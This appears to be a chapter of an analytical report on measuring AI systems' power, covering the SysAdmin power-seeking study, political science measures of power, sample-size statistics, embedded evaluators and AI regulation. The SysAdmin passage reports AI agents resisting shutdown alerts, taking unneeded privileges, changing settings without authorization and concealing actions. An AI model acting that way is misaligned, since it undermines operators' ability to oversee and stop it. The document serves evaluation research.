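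*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) used more realistic work. It gave seven models control of an isolated Linux computer and asked them to do ordinary maintenance, such as configuring services and managing user accounts. Each run had ten tasks in a single conversation. Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions, so the models attempted 2,800 tasks in total.

The researchers define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires. They divide it into five categories:

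- *self-preservation*, such as resisting shutdown
- *increasing autonomy*, such as taking on privileges the task doesn't need
- *resource acquisition*, such as hoarding computing resources or collecting unnecessary data
- *environment modification*, such as changing settings without authorization
- *strategic concealment*, such as hiding what it has done.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. Environment modification was the most common category. The table gives each model's corrected rate and a separate score for resisting a change of goal, which the researchers did not count as power-seeking.

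| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Resistance to a changed goal (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the confirmed cases, but its figure is probably too high. It often finished a task and went straight on to the next one in the queue, guessing the instructions. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this as hallucination rather than an attempt to gain power.

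Grok 4 Fast may also seek power more often than its record of no cases in 400 tasks suggests. It tended to give up on hard tasks after a few turns, and across all the models, power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer. Its record is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or more if the tasks were too alike, and every run used the same ten tasks in the same order.

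The rates in the last column of the table depend heavily on how "resisting termination" is defined. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to stop work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, usually because it took them for an attempt to trick it. An assessor who counted every refusal as resisting termination would get a far higher rate than 1%. But a model that stops for anyone who claims to be in charge would be easy to sabotage, so some suspicion is desirable. To decide which refusals count, an assessor must judge who had the authority to give the order and whether the model could have known.

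To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, go beyond its tasks and keep running when told to stop. The judge, which was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged all 40 of these runs. This positive control shows that the judge could catch blatant cases in one model, but it might have missed subtler ones. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had cleared and assumed that the rest were harmless.

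A threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks when models faced only a warning that they would be terminated for failing too many tests, compared with 14 of 700 with no such warning. This difference could easily be due to chance. The threat did lead Claude Opus 4.6 to go back more often to repair earlier tasks it had failed, and it openly gave avoiding termination as its reason.

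### Trying and succeeding

A rate of power-seeking shows how often a system tries to gain power in a certain kind of task, while M shows what happens if it acts. Both figures are needed to estimate how often it will succeed:

chance of success = chance that the system tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose one system tries to get into a hospital's patient records in 5% of its tasks, but only one attempt in 100,000 works. Another tries in one task in 10,000, but half its attempts work. Over a million tasks, the first would succeed about 0.5 times on average and the second 50 times. Ranking the systems by how often they seek power would put the first higher, even though the second would succeed more often. Better hospital security might sharply reduce the chance of success without changing how often the systems try.

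The chance that a system tries and the chance that it succeeds can also affect each other. A system might try more often when it expects to succeed, or when an honest approach keeps failing, as the results for longer tasks in SysAdmin suggest. The assessor should therefore measure how often the system tries in circumstances like those of the entry, rather than use a rate from a different kind of work.

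A power profile doesn't show why a system acts. The petition chatbots urged people to sign because researchers had told them to. A chatbot that decided on its own to promote the same petitions might have the same effect, and its entry could show the same M, but the remedy would be different. Rules for campaigns could restrain an operator who gives such instructions, whereas a model that acts without being told to needs retraining, closer supervision or fewer permissions. A low rate of power-seeking offers little protection against the operator, because an obedient model can give its operator a great deal of power without seeking any for itself.

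Power can also grow without anyone seeking it, as when a hospital comes to depend on the system that writes its letters. A test like SysAdmin wouldn't detect this, because the hospital's alternatives have changed, not the system's behavior.

SysAdmin also couldn't measure power over an institution, because its isolated computer had no security staff to notice an unauthorized login and revoke it. To fill in an entry for a real company, an assessor would need to know how often its staff catch such a login and how much the agent could do before being caught.

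## When a profile can be reduced to one number

A minister with profiles of two AI systems, each with forty entries, will probably want to know which system is more powerful. Sometimes she can tell from the profiles alone. More often, she first has to decide what she needs the comparison for.

Dahl held that three measures of power cannot validly be combined into one scale: the range of things a person can get others to do, the number of people affected, and how much the person changes the odds that they comply. His power over ten examination students and the police's power over drivers in New Haven differed on all three, so he declined to rank them.

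Dahl accepted comparisons in which two of the three quantities are the same. If two people try to influence the same senators on the same bill, the one who changes the odds more has more power. Comparing ranges of responses or numbers of people is harder. Dahl imagined that he could get his son to take a bath every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbor could get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. It isn't obvious that Dahl's two responses show more power than the neighbor's one. Counting people has a similar problem, because winning over 49 undergraduates isn't equivalent to winning over 49 senators.

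Dahl pointed out that every comparison treats some different things as alike, even a comparison of two tax bills that the Senate passed in different years. A single number for power is therefore possible, as long as its purpose is decided first.

### Thirty-four senators

The two lists of 34 senators that Dahl and his colleagues drew up show how much a single ranking can hide. Senator George, for example, ranked above Senator Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that George supported and Knowland opposed than one that Knowland supported and George opposed. The researchers divided the senators into high, medium and low influence on each of two subjects:

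| | High on foreign policy | Medium on foreign policy | Low on foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on taxes and the economy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium on taxes and the economy | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Low on taxes and the economy | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Twelve senators ranked high in influence on taxes and twelve on foreign policy, but only George, Hoey and Maybank ranked high on both. Chance would have produced about four. Six of the top twelve on taxes were in the lowest group on foreign policy, including McCarran, who ranked seventh on taxes and last on foreign policy. The rank correlation between the two lists is about −0.3, weak enough to be due to chance.

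Averaging the two lists would have placed Hayden and Ellender side by side, at 12 and 12.5. Hayden tied for first on foreign policy and for 22nd on taxes, while Ellender ranked 22nd on foreign policy and third on taxes. A president would therefore have wanted Hayden's help with a treaty but Ellender's with a tax bill.

The chameleon problem affects these lists too. Dahl suggested, without evidence, that Hoey might have followed George. If so, only two senators would have been influential on both subjects.

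### Power that depends on the definition

Formal definitions of power can disagree even about a committee of three. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compared five definitions and found at least four different meanings. Suppose the three members have equal chances of affecting the committee's decision but no influence on one another. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik measured power by how often a member would cast the deciding vote, which gives each member a power of 1/3. By Dahl's definition, each member has zero power over the others, because no member changes what another does.

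Riker's other example is a committee whose members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and decide by majority. The members can join a coalition in six orders. The largest member completes the majority in four of them and each of the others in one, so Shapley and Shubik's measure gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Riker's alternative counts how often each member belongs to the winning coalition, which gives 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Both methods give the member with 49 votes the same power as the member with one, because either can complete a majority with the largest member and neither can win without it.

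The choice of definition matters for AI because Shapley and Shubik's figures always add up to 1, so an AI system could gain power on that scale only if somebody else lost it. Bales treats it as an open question whether an AI system's gain is people's loss. Using an index built from such shares would settle that question by definition, whereas Dahl's measure leaves it open because everyone's M can rise at once.

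Riker admitted that he first wanted to banish the concept of power, but he settled for asking that each definition specify what kind of cause it measures.

### Stronger on every entry

The safest way to rank two systems is by *dominance*, which needs no weights. One system dominates another if its effect is at least as large in every entry and larger in at least one. The two systems' entries must cover the same targets, issues and circumstances and use the same baseline, and the stronger system must not cost more to use.

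George ranked above 29 of the other 33 senators on both Senate lists, so he dominated those 29 regardless of the relative importance of taxes and foreign policy. But one senator dominates the other in only about two in five of all possible pairs, and this share falls as the number of issues grows. If systems' ranks on different issues were unrelated, one system would dominate the other in half of all pairs with two issues, but in only one of every 512 pairs with ten.

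Dominance resembles what Tarsney calls *inclusion*, in which the stronger position has all the options of the weaker one and more. But one system can dominate another without having all its options. Suppose system X can raise support for a tax by 20 points or doctors' acceptance of a drug by 20 points, but can run only one campaign at a time. System Y can raise both by 15 points at once. X has the larger effect on each entry, but it can't raise both together as Y can. An assessor who uses dominance should therefore check that a system can produce its listed effects together.

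Tarsney also considers looser orderings in which outcomes can be swapped for one another, so that a choice between two lamps counts the same as a choice between two loans. These orderings rank more pairs of positions, but only by ignoring which issue each choice is about. Under one of them, an agent with randomly chosen goals isn't always more likely to choose the position with more power.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose unless something is known about their goals. The proof relies on an example that works just as well for a single entry in a profile. Suppose a hospital would otherwise choose at random among four suppliers, and two AI systems can influence the choice:

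| | Chance that a favored supplier wins | Chance that a feared supplier wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither system acts | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The first system can strike one supplier off the list | 1/3 | 0 |
| The second system can promote one supplier | 1/2 | 1/6 |

A nurse who would accept any supplier except one that sells faulty pumps should prefer the first system, which can rule that supplier out. A supplier that wants the contract for itself should prefer the second. Tarsney calls agents like the nurse "easy to please" and agents like the supplier "hard to please". Neither system is more powerful for every purpose, even though both affect the same target on the same issue.

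The exception is a system with nearly absolute power. A system that could almost always get the hospital to pick any given supplier would serve both the nurse and the supplier better than either of the other systems. Tarsney expects rankings by power to be less useful when many parties keep each other in check.

### What the weights are for

When neither system dominates, an assessor can still rank them by giving each entry a weight and taking an average. The effects in this table are invented:

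| Entry | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Whether residents vote for a local tax | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Whether doctors sign a drafted letter | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Whether engineers accept a change to their code | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Average if the second entry counts double | 0.073 | 0.100 |

X leads if all three entries count equally, but Y leads once the second entry counts for about 15% more than the first. The third entry doesn't affect the order because the systems tie on it.

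Equal weighting isn't neutral, because its result depends on how the assessor divided the entries. Suppose the hospital asks for separate entries on junior and senior doctors, and each system affects both groups equally. With four equally weighted entries, Y now leads X by 0.100 to 0.073, although neither system has changed. The hospital had a good reason to split the entry, but that reason had nothing to do with how much doctors matter compared with voters. Thorstad's objection to counting Dreamland's states applies here too.

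Weights need a stated purpose. An election regulator could give the first entry all the weight, and a hospital could give it none. A government department responsible for both might estimate the harm that each response would cause and multiply it by the effect on the odds. The result would be useful, but it would be the department's own estimate of expected harm, and another department could reasonably get a different number.

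An average also lets weakness on one entry offset strength on another, so a system that could do one terrible thing would look safer if it were useless at everything else. Someone worried about the single worst outcome might do better to compare each system's largest effect, after adjusting the effects for harm.

### How far AI power transfers

The best argument for a single number is that the resources behind an AI system's power can serve many ends. Baldwin contrasted the owner of an oil field, who can readily exchange it for a factory, with a state that can deter nuclear attack but can't easily turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. A company with a data center is more like the owner of the oil field, because it can use the same chips to write software or run political conversations. Tarsney gives money, energy and computation as examples of resources that could improve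 an agent's prospects whatever its goals, although this is an idealization.

Money also buys AI labor quickly, and more easily than a foreign ministry could buy diplomatic influence. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

Baldwin proposed low transferability only as a working assumption for the following decade, partly because he thought his colleagues were assuming too much of it. The assumption may not hold for AI.

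One number could replace the whole profile if systems that are strong on one entry were nearly always strong on the others. Researchers have looked for this pattern in AI models' abilities using factor analysis, a statistical method that tests whether a few hidden quantities could explain the correlations among many scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed scores that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Ninety-six model configurations had scores on all twelve standard tests (benchmarks). Every benchmark correlated positively with every other, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

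A simple average was also good at predicting scores it didn't include. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tool use and predicted each one from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of those eleven explained about 77% of the variation in the scores being predicted.

Other studies mostly agree. In a 2026 analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, though its scores also came from Artificial Analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an older study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6%. A study of 29 models instead found three moderately correlated factors, for language modeling, comprehension and reasoning. The number of factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for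 which ones to keep.

Part of the pattern arises because newer models tend to do better on everything, so a ranking that includes old and new models is largely a ranking by age. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date cut that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks shared from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no drop. A single score is therefore probably better for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model than for comparing two models released in the same month.

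Zhu also found that three factors predicted the missing scores a little better than the simple average, explaining about 81% of the variation. The factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A leaderboard's single score is therefore a good summary of ability, but it probably omits some useful information.

### Rising together from different levels

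One company's results can still differ greatly from task to task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing code to run finished models.

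This is consistent with the factor studies. A high correlation means that a model that does better than its rivals on one task usually does better on others, but the model can still be better at some tasks than at others. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates rose, but the rate for the longer tasks stayed lower.

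A number that ranks systems well can therefore be a poor guide to what any of them can do. A manager choosing between two agents might need only the ranking, but she needs the 25% figure to decide whether to let the better one write serving code unsupervised.

The gap between ability and power is larger, because a benchmark has no targets who can refuse, find another supplier or ask a lawyer. A company can switch its chips from writing code to persuading people in an afternoon, but it can't change a tribunal's rules or a hospital's permissions that quickly. The petition chatbots' effects on opinions had almost no correlation with their effects on signatures, which is weak evidence against a common factor for power.

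Researchers could run a more direct test based on Zhu's method. They would measure thirty AI systems' effects on the odds for the same dozen entries, then hide one entry at a time and predict it from the other eleven. If the errors were too small to change any decision, assessors could skip that entry's experiment for the next system. The test should include systems released at about the same time, or it might show only that newer systems have more power over everyone.

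The test might well support several numbers instead of one. Changing adults' opinions on ten different policies seems likely to require the same abilities each time, and AI models were more persuasive than humans on all ten that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested. One figure for policy opinions could then replace ten entries. We have much less reason to expect that figure to predict whether a hospital will keep paying for a system or whether a cryptographer will accept its proof. A total in bits puts an upper limit on every entry, but that limit is informative only if the total is very low.

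### The AI Power Disparity Index

A composite index combines many indicators into a summary that people can follow from year to year. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose one for power over AI in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025). They hope to repeat the success of the Human Development Index, which drew attention to health and education as well as income. Another model is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The proposed index would track academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments, but it is still a concept, with no data or chosen indicators.

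Kim and colleagues' design has much in common with a power profile. They say it is futile to look for one absolute number for an actor's power over everyone else. Instead, they describe each relationship between two groups by its bases, means, scope and degree (the effect on the odds), and by its costs to each side. They plan to publish a profile of each group, a set of figures for each pair and a written report, but they leave open how to combine the figures.

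For that and other decisions, they recommend the Delphi method. Experts from all four groups would answer questionnaires anonymously, read a summary of the answers, and revise their own until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is important because some experts may have power over others. For example, a small charity's representative might hesitate to contradict a company that funds it. The method is a reasonable way to agree on weights, but the weights might differ if the panel had more company researchers and fewer charity workers.

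An index that adds the bases of power to its degree can overstate power. Dahl thought that a person's resources and methods help to compare power only if they help to predict how others will respond. Suppose a technology company's computing power lets it influence what universities study. An index that adds the computing power to the influence counts the same power twice. If the universities ignore the company, the index still counts the computing power as power over them. A profile avoids this by recording resources as an explanation of the effect instead of adding them to it.

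The four groups are also very broad. The dispute over Claude would appear as a relationship between governments and the technology sector, which would combine the Pentagon's failure to change Anthropic's terms with its possible success in making other contractors more compliant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the groups aren't uniform and suggest that the final index could divide the technology sector into ten parts. But they deliberately chose to measure the people and organizations that shape AI, so the index would still leave out AI systems as holders of power, and the petition chatbots could appear only as part of someone else's power.

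The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index is a poor precedent for adding up power over different issues. It squares each firm's share of a market and adds the squares, which works because every share measures the same thing, such as sales. The Human Development Index is a closer match because it combines unlike things, but users who reject its weights can look up health, education and income separately. The AI index would allow this too if any total came with the figures behind it.

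A rising total wouldn't always be bad. Kim and colleagues think governments should have more power than companies to make regulations, and they don't aim for equal power. If the total fell because governments had lost that power, the drop would wrongly suggest progress, so readers would need to see which relationship had changed.

Kim and colleagues follow a handbook, from the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that calls for an analysis of uncertainty and sensitivity. This means the index's publishers should recalculate it with a range of plausible weights and report which rankings hold. In the invented example, X's lead over Y disappears when the second entry counts for 15% more than the first. Unless the panel can defend its weights that precisely, it should report X and Y as tied.

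## Filling in a profile during evaluation

Take the hospital that is deciding whether to buy an AI system for drafting discharge letters. Its managers worry that the drafts will recommend a follow-up appointment whenever there is any doubt, and that busy doctors will sign them. An assessor could check this in six steps:

1. Choose entries that could change the hospital's decision. In this one, the target is the hospital's doctors and the issue is whether they recommend a follow-up.
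2. Fix the baseline before collecting results, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterward. Here it is the letters that doctors write without the system.
3. Choose the kind of evidence: a randomized trial, a simulation, a withdrawal test, records of ordinary use, or expert judgment.
4. Estimate the effect on the odds and the costs to both sides. A doctor who rejects a draft has to rewrite it, so the assessor should time how long that takes.
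5. Repeat the test in other circumstances, such as night shifts or a different setup of the same system.
6. Report each estimate with its margin of error, and leave a field blank if nobody has tested it.

An assessor who skips the fifth step can badly understate a system's power. In their 2025 study of UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues used the model, instructions and training behind each conversation to predict which 500 would be most persuasive. Those conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup. The prediction for each conversation came from data that excluded it, which guards against selecting conversations that were persuasive only by chance. An assessor who tested only a typical setup would have missed about 40% of the opinion change that the best setups produced.

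The software around a model also affects the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The hospital should therefore test the complete product it would buy.

### Evidence for users, institutions and states

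Randomized trials suit measuring a system's influence on individual users, because researchers can recruit thousands of people and randomly assign some to talk to the system. Records of ordinary use can then show how often such conversations happen outside a study. Replacing the conversation with something simpler can give misleading results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, so a test that used only written messages would have understated the effect by about 30%.

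There are fewer institutions than individual users to study, and staff within an institution influence one another. A group of hospitals could introduce the letter-writing system in a random order, with those still waiting as the baseline. For errors too dangerous to plant in real letters, doctors could work through invented patient files. This simulation needs people who can refuse or intervene, and SysAdmin's isolated computer had none. Withdrawing the system can test how much an institution depends on it.

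Researchers can rarely experiment on states. Testing whether a government gives in when a supplier cuts off its AI would require cutting it off. There are also too few states to detect small effects reliably. Even if researchers could randomly divide all 193 members of the United Nations into two groups, they could reliably detect only effects of about 18 percentage points or more on a response with a probability of around 30%. The two groups wouldn't be independent either, since governments watch and bargain with each other.

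An assessor can still run experiments on parts of a state. For example, a trial could test whether briefings drafted by AI change officials' recommendations. This would measure power over the officials but not over the state, because a minister or a court might overrule them. For the state itself, the assessor has to rely on past disputes, exercises and expert judgment. Experts should give two probabilities for the government's response, one if the system's holder acts and one if it doesn't. The second is the baseline, which would be left out if experts were asked only how powerful the system is.

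### The price in participants

Small effects take very large experiments to detect. A common standard is that an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. In terms of Dahl's two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and their difference M, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / M²

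The formula divides by the square of M, so an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. The table assumes that p₁ and p₂ average 30%, so the 3-point effect is a rise from 28.5% to 31.5%.

| Effect to detect (percentage points) | People in each group | People for twenty separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 330 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 3,660 | 146,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1.3 million |

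The hospital would need even more letters than this. If the system drafted a random selection of letters, a doctor might pick up its habits and use them in her own letters, so it is safer to assign each doctor to a single group. But one doctor's letters tend to be alike, so each extra letter from her adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of letters per doctor and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are. With 50 letters per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, the hospital would need 3.45 times as many letters, from about 250 doctors in each group, which few hospitals could manage alone.

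Twenty entries also give twenty chances of a false alarm. If the system had no effect on any of them, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Setting a stricter standard for each entry, so that the overall chance stays below 5%, nearly doubles the number of people needed. Comparing subgroups also requires more people. Detecting a 3-point difference between the effects on junior and senior doctors takes about four times as many people as detecting a 3-point effect on doctors as a whole.

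Entries with the same kind of target can share a baseline group. If one group of voters had a neutral conversation and then answered questions on all twenty issues, the assessor would need 21 groups (about 77,000 people) instead of 40. This doesn't help with a profile that covers very different targets, because nurses, for example, couldn't serve as the baseline for voters.

Hackenburg and colleagues had about that many participants, 76,977, but spread them unevenly over 707 issues, an average of 109 people per issue. The first conversation in the first study used only 10 issue positions, while the second and third studies divided 47,417 people among 697, or about 68 each. With 109 people in two equal groups, an experiment on a yes-or-no response could reliably detect only effects of about 25 percentage points or more.

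The researchers got more out of their sample than this suggests. They asked for people's opinions before and after the conversation and adjusted for the earlier answers. If those explained half the variation in the later ones, the experiment would need only half as many people. But they designed the study to compare models and methods across many issues, and it is far more informative about those comparisons than about any single issue.

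### Borrowing from similar entries

Partial pooling is a way to get more precise entries without recruiting more people. It combines each entry's result with the average of similar entries, and gives the average more weight when the entry's own result is less certain.

Suppose an assessor measures a chatbot's effect on support for twenty policies, with about 260 people in each group. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 4 points, meaning that roughly two-thirds of such estimates would fall within 4 points of the truth. The average effect is 8 points, but the estimate for one policy, a sugar tax, is 16. Some of the gap is probably luck, because the highest of twenty noisy estimates is usually too high. The pooled estimate is

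w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average of all entries, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across policies, which the assessor estimates from the data. If τ is 3 points, w is 9/25, or 0.36, and the pooled estimate for the sugar tax is 10.9 points. Its standard error falls from 4 points to about 2.4, ignoring uncertainty about τ and the average. Without pooling, the assessor would need nearly three times as many people to get the same precision.

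The method assumes that, before seeing the results, the assessor has no reason to expect any entry to be higher or lower than the rest. That may be reasonable if the entries are twenty policies, but not if they are a mixture of policies and hospital contracts.

Pooling can also understate the entry that matters most. If the chatbot really had a 16-point effect on support for the sugar tax, perhaps because it had found an unusually convincing false claim, pooling would reduce the estimate to 10.9. The assessor should publish both figures and retest any entry that stands out. The twenty small experiments would take about 10,500 people, and retesting one entry with 3,660 in each group would add about 7,300. This approach needs far fewer people than running every experiment at full size, but it could miss small effects in the other nineteen.

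### Tests by subject

AI developers already test their models separately by subject. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, laboratory experiment planning, and offensive cybersecurity. These assessments supplemented the tests under its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

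Those thresholds resemble the issue field of a profile, but they seldom name a target. The biology threshold in the 2025 version concerned how much a model would help novices beyond the tools available in 2021. It specified a user and a baseline, but not whose decision the model might change. Google DeepMind came closer to naming a target in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings.

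For some dangers, it makes sense to leave out the target. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous whoever the victims are. But a system that can break into a small shop's server may be unable to break into a bank's. Crossing a cybersecurity threshold could therefore prompt a developer to write separate entries for banks, hospitals and power companies.

Thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A profile wouldn't have settled this, because the pace of research is mostly a matter of power to do something, not power over anyone.

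Most tests of AI agents don't resemble the work of public agencies. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers on such tests against criteria drawn from research on public administration. Under these criteria, a benchmark should cover connected steps of a process, use realistic tasks, include work specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness. None met all the criteria. Cost was reported in 20.7% and fairness in 1.9%, and one paper reported both.

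The count of process-based benchmarks is unreliable because the language model's ratings agreed poorly with those of human readers on that criterion. But the model generally counted criteria as met more often than the readers did, so the finding that no benchmark met every criterion is probably sound.

Testing the whole process matters because a mistake can enter before or after the decision. Rystrøm and colleagues point to failures in the Dutch benefits system and in MIDAS, an automated system in Michigan, which studies blamed on too much attention to decisions and too little to the steps around them. They advise agencies to treat a missing measure as a limit on what a benchmark can show, never as reassurance. Even a benchmark that met all their criteria could leave the effect on the odds blank, because it might test how well an agent handles a benefit claim without testing whether an official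 would overrule the agent.

### What embedded evaluators can observe

Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can cause harm while its developer uses it internally, the danger depends partly on the developer's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the first reason, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

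In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out what OpenAI's assessors may see. Each assessor gets only part of it, but together these materials could help with several parts of a profile:

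| Material | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models and versions saved during training | Which system is the holder |
| Source code and technical documentation | Means and circumstances |
| Transcripts from training and evaluation | Reliability, and how often agents attempt something |
| Monitoring records | How soon the developer notices and can intervene |
| A model's unedited reasoning | Why it acted |

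The assessors' access has large gaps. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests.

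Evaluators may also learn things they can't publish. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its agreement it can't publish those results. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public version of a profile would have blanks for the kind of model that most requires inside access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up research, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

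An entry should rate the quality of the assessor's evidence separately from how much of it readers can check, because publishing more doesn't always mean the evidence was better. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published without redactions, but it was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

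Embedded evaluators mostly see the holder's side of a relationship. They can study the developer's own employees as targets, but without access to a hospital, they can't watch a doctor decide whether to sign a letter or find out how the hospital would cope if it lost the system.

### When the model changes

Developers may replace a model before an assessor has finished testing it. If a trial takes three months and the developer updates its system every two, the profile will always describe a system that is no longer in use. Assessors can't assume that old results apply to a new version, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

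Much of the work on the target's side can be reused for a new model, because a new model doesn't change who signs a hospital's letters or how many secretaries the hospital employs. The assessor can also keep the list of entries, the questionnaires, the invented patient files and the scoring method. The old baseline results remain useful for a while, but people's behavior changes, so each new test should include at least a small new baseline group.

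The old effects can be a starting point for estimating the new ones, just as partial pooling uses the average of similar entries. They should count for less if the model, its tools or its instructions have changed a lot. Running identical tests on old and new models can show where to look for changes. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with its own pre-release versions. An assessor could run inexpensive simulations on the old and new models for every entry, then repeat the full trial only where the results had changed or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

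Evaluators can also assess a developer over a fixed period instead of each model separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. This approach suits entries about a developer's internal systems, which can change without any public release. A hospital needs entries tied to the version it uses, and its contract could require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, its tools or its instructions.

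## Profiles in law and regulation

A regulator must decide which companies its rules cover. Some laws base this on whether a single number passes a threshold. Others base it on who relies on a company or on the activity in which it has power, which is closer to an entry in a profile.

| Rule | Holder | Target | Issue | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Not specified | Not specified | More than 10²⁵ training operations |
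| EU Digital Services Act | An online platform or search engine | Its users in the EU | Not specified | At least 45 million users a month |
| UK strategic market status | A large technology company | People and businesses that use one of its services | One digital activity, such as general search | Entrenched market power and strategic significance |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A technology supplier | Financial firms in the EU | Whether they can keep essential services running | Reliance, substitutability and the effects of a failure |
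| Utah's acne pilot | An AI system from Nolla Health | Adults with acne, and the doctors who review its work | Which cream or gel a patient gets | State approval, in stages |

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, these include models with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

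A developer can estimate this number before training starts. For many language models, a good approximation is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20% more text, it would be over.

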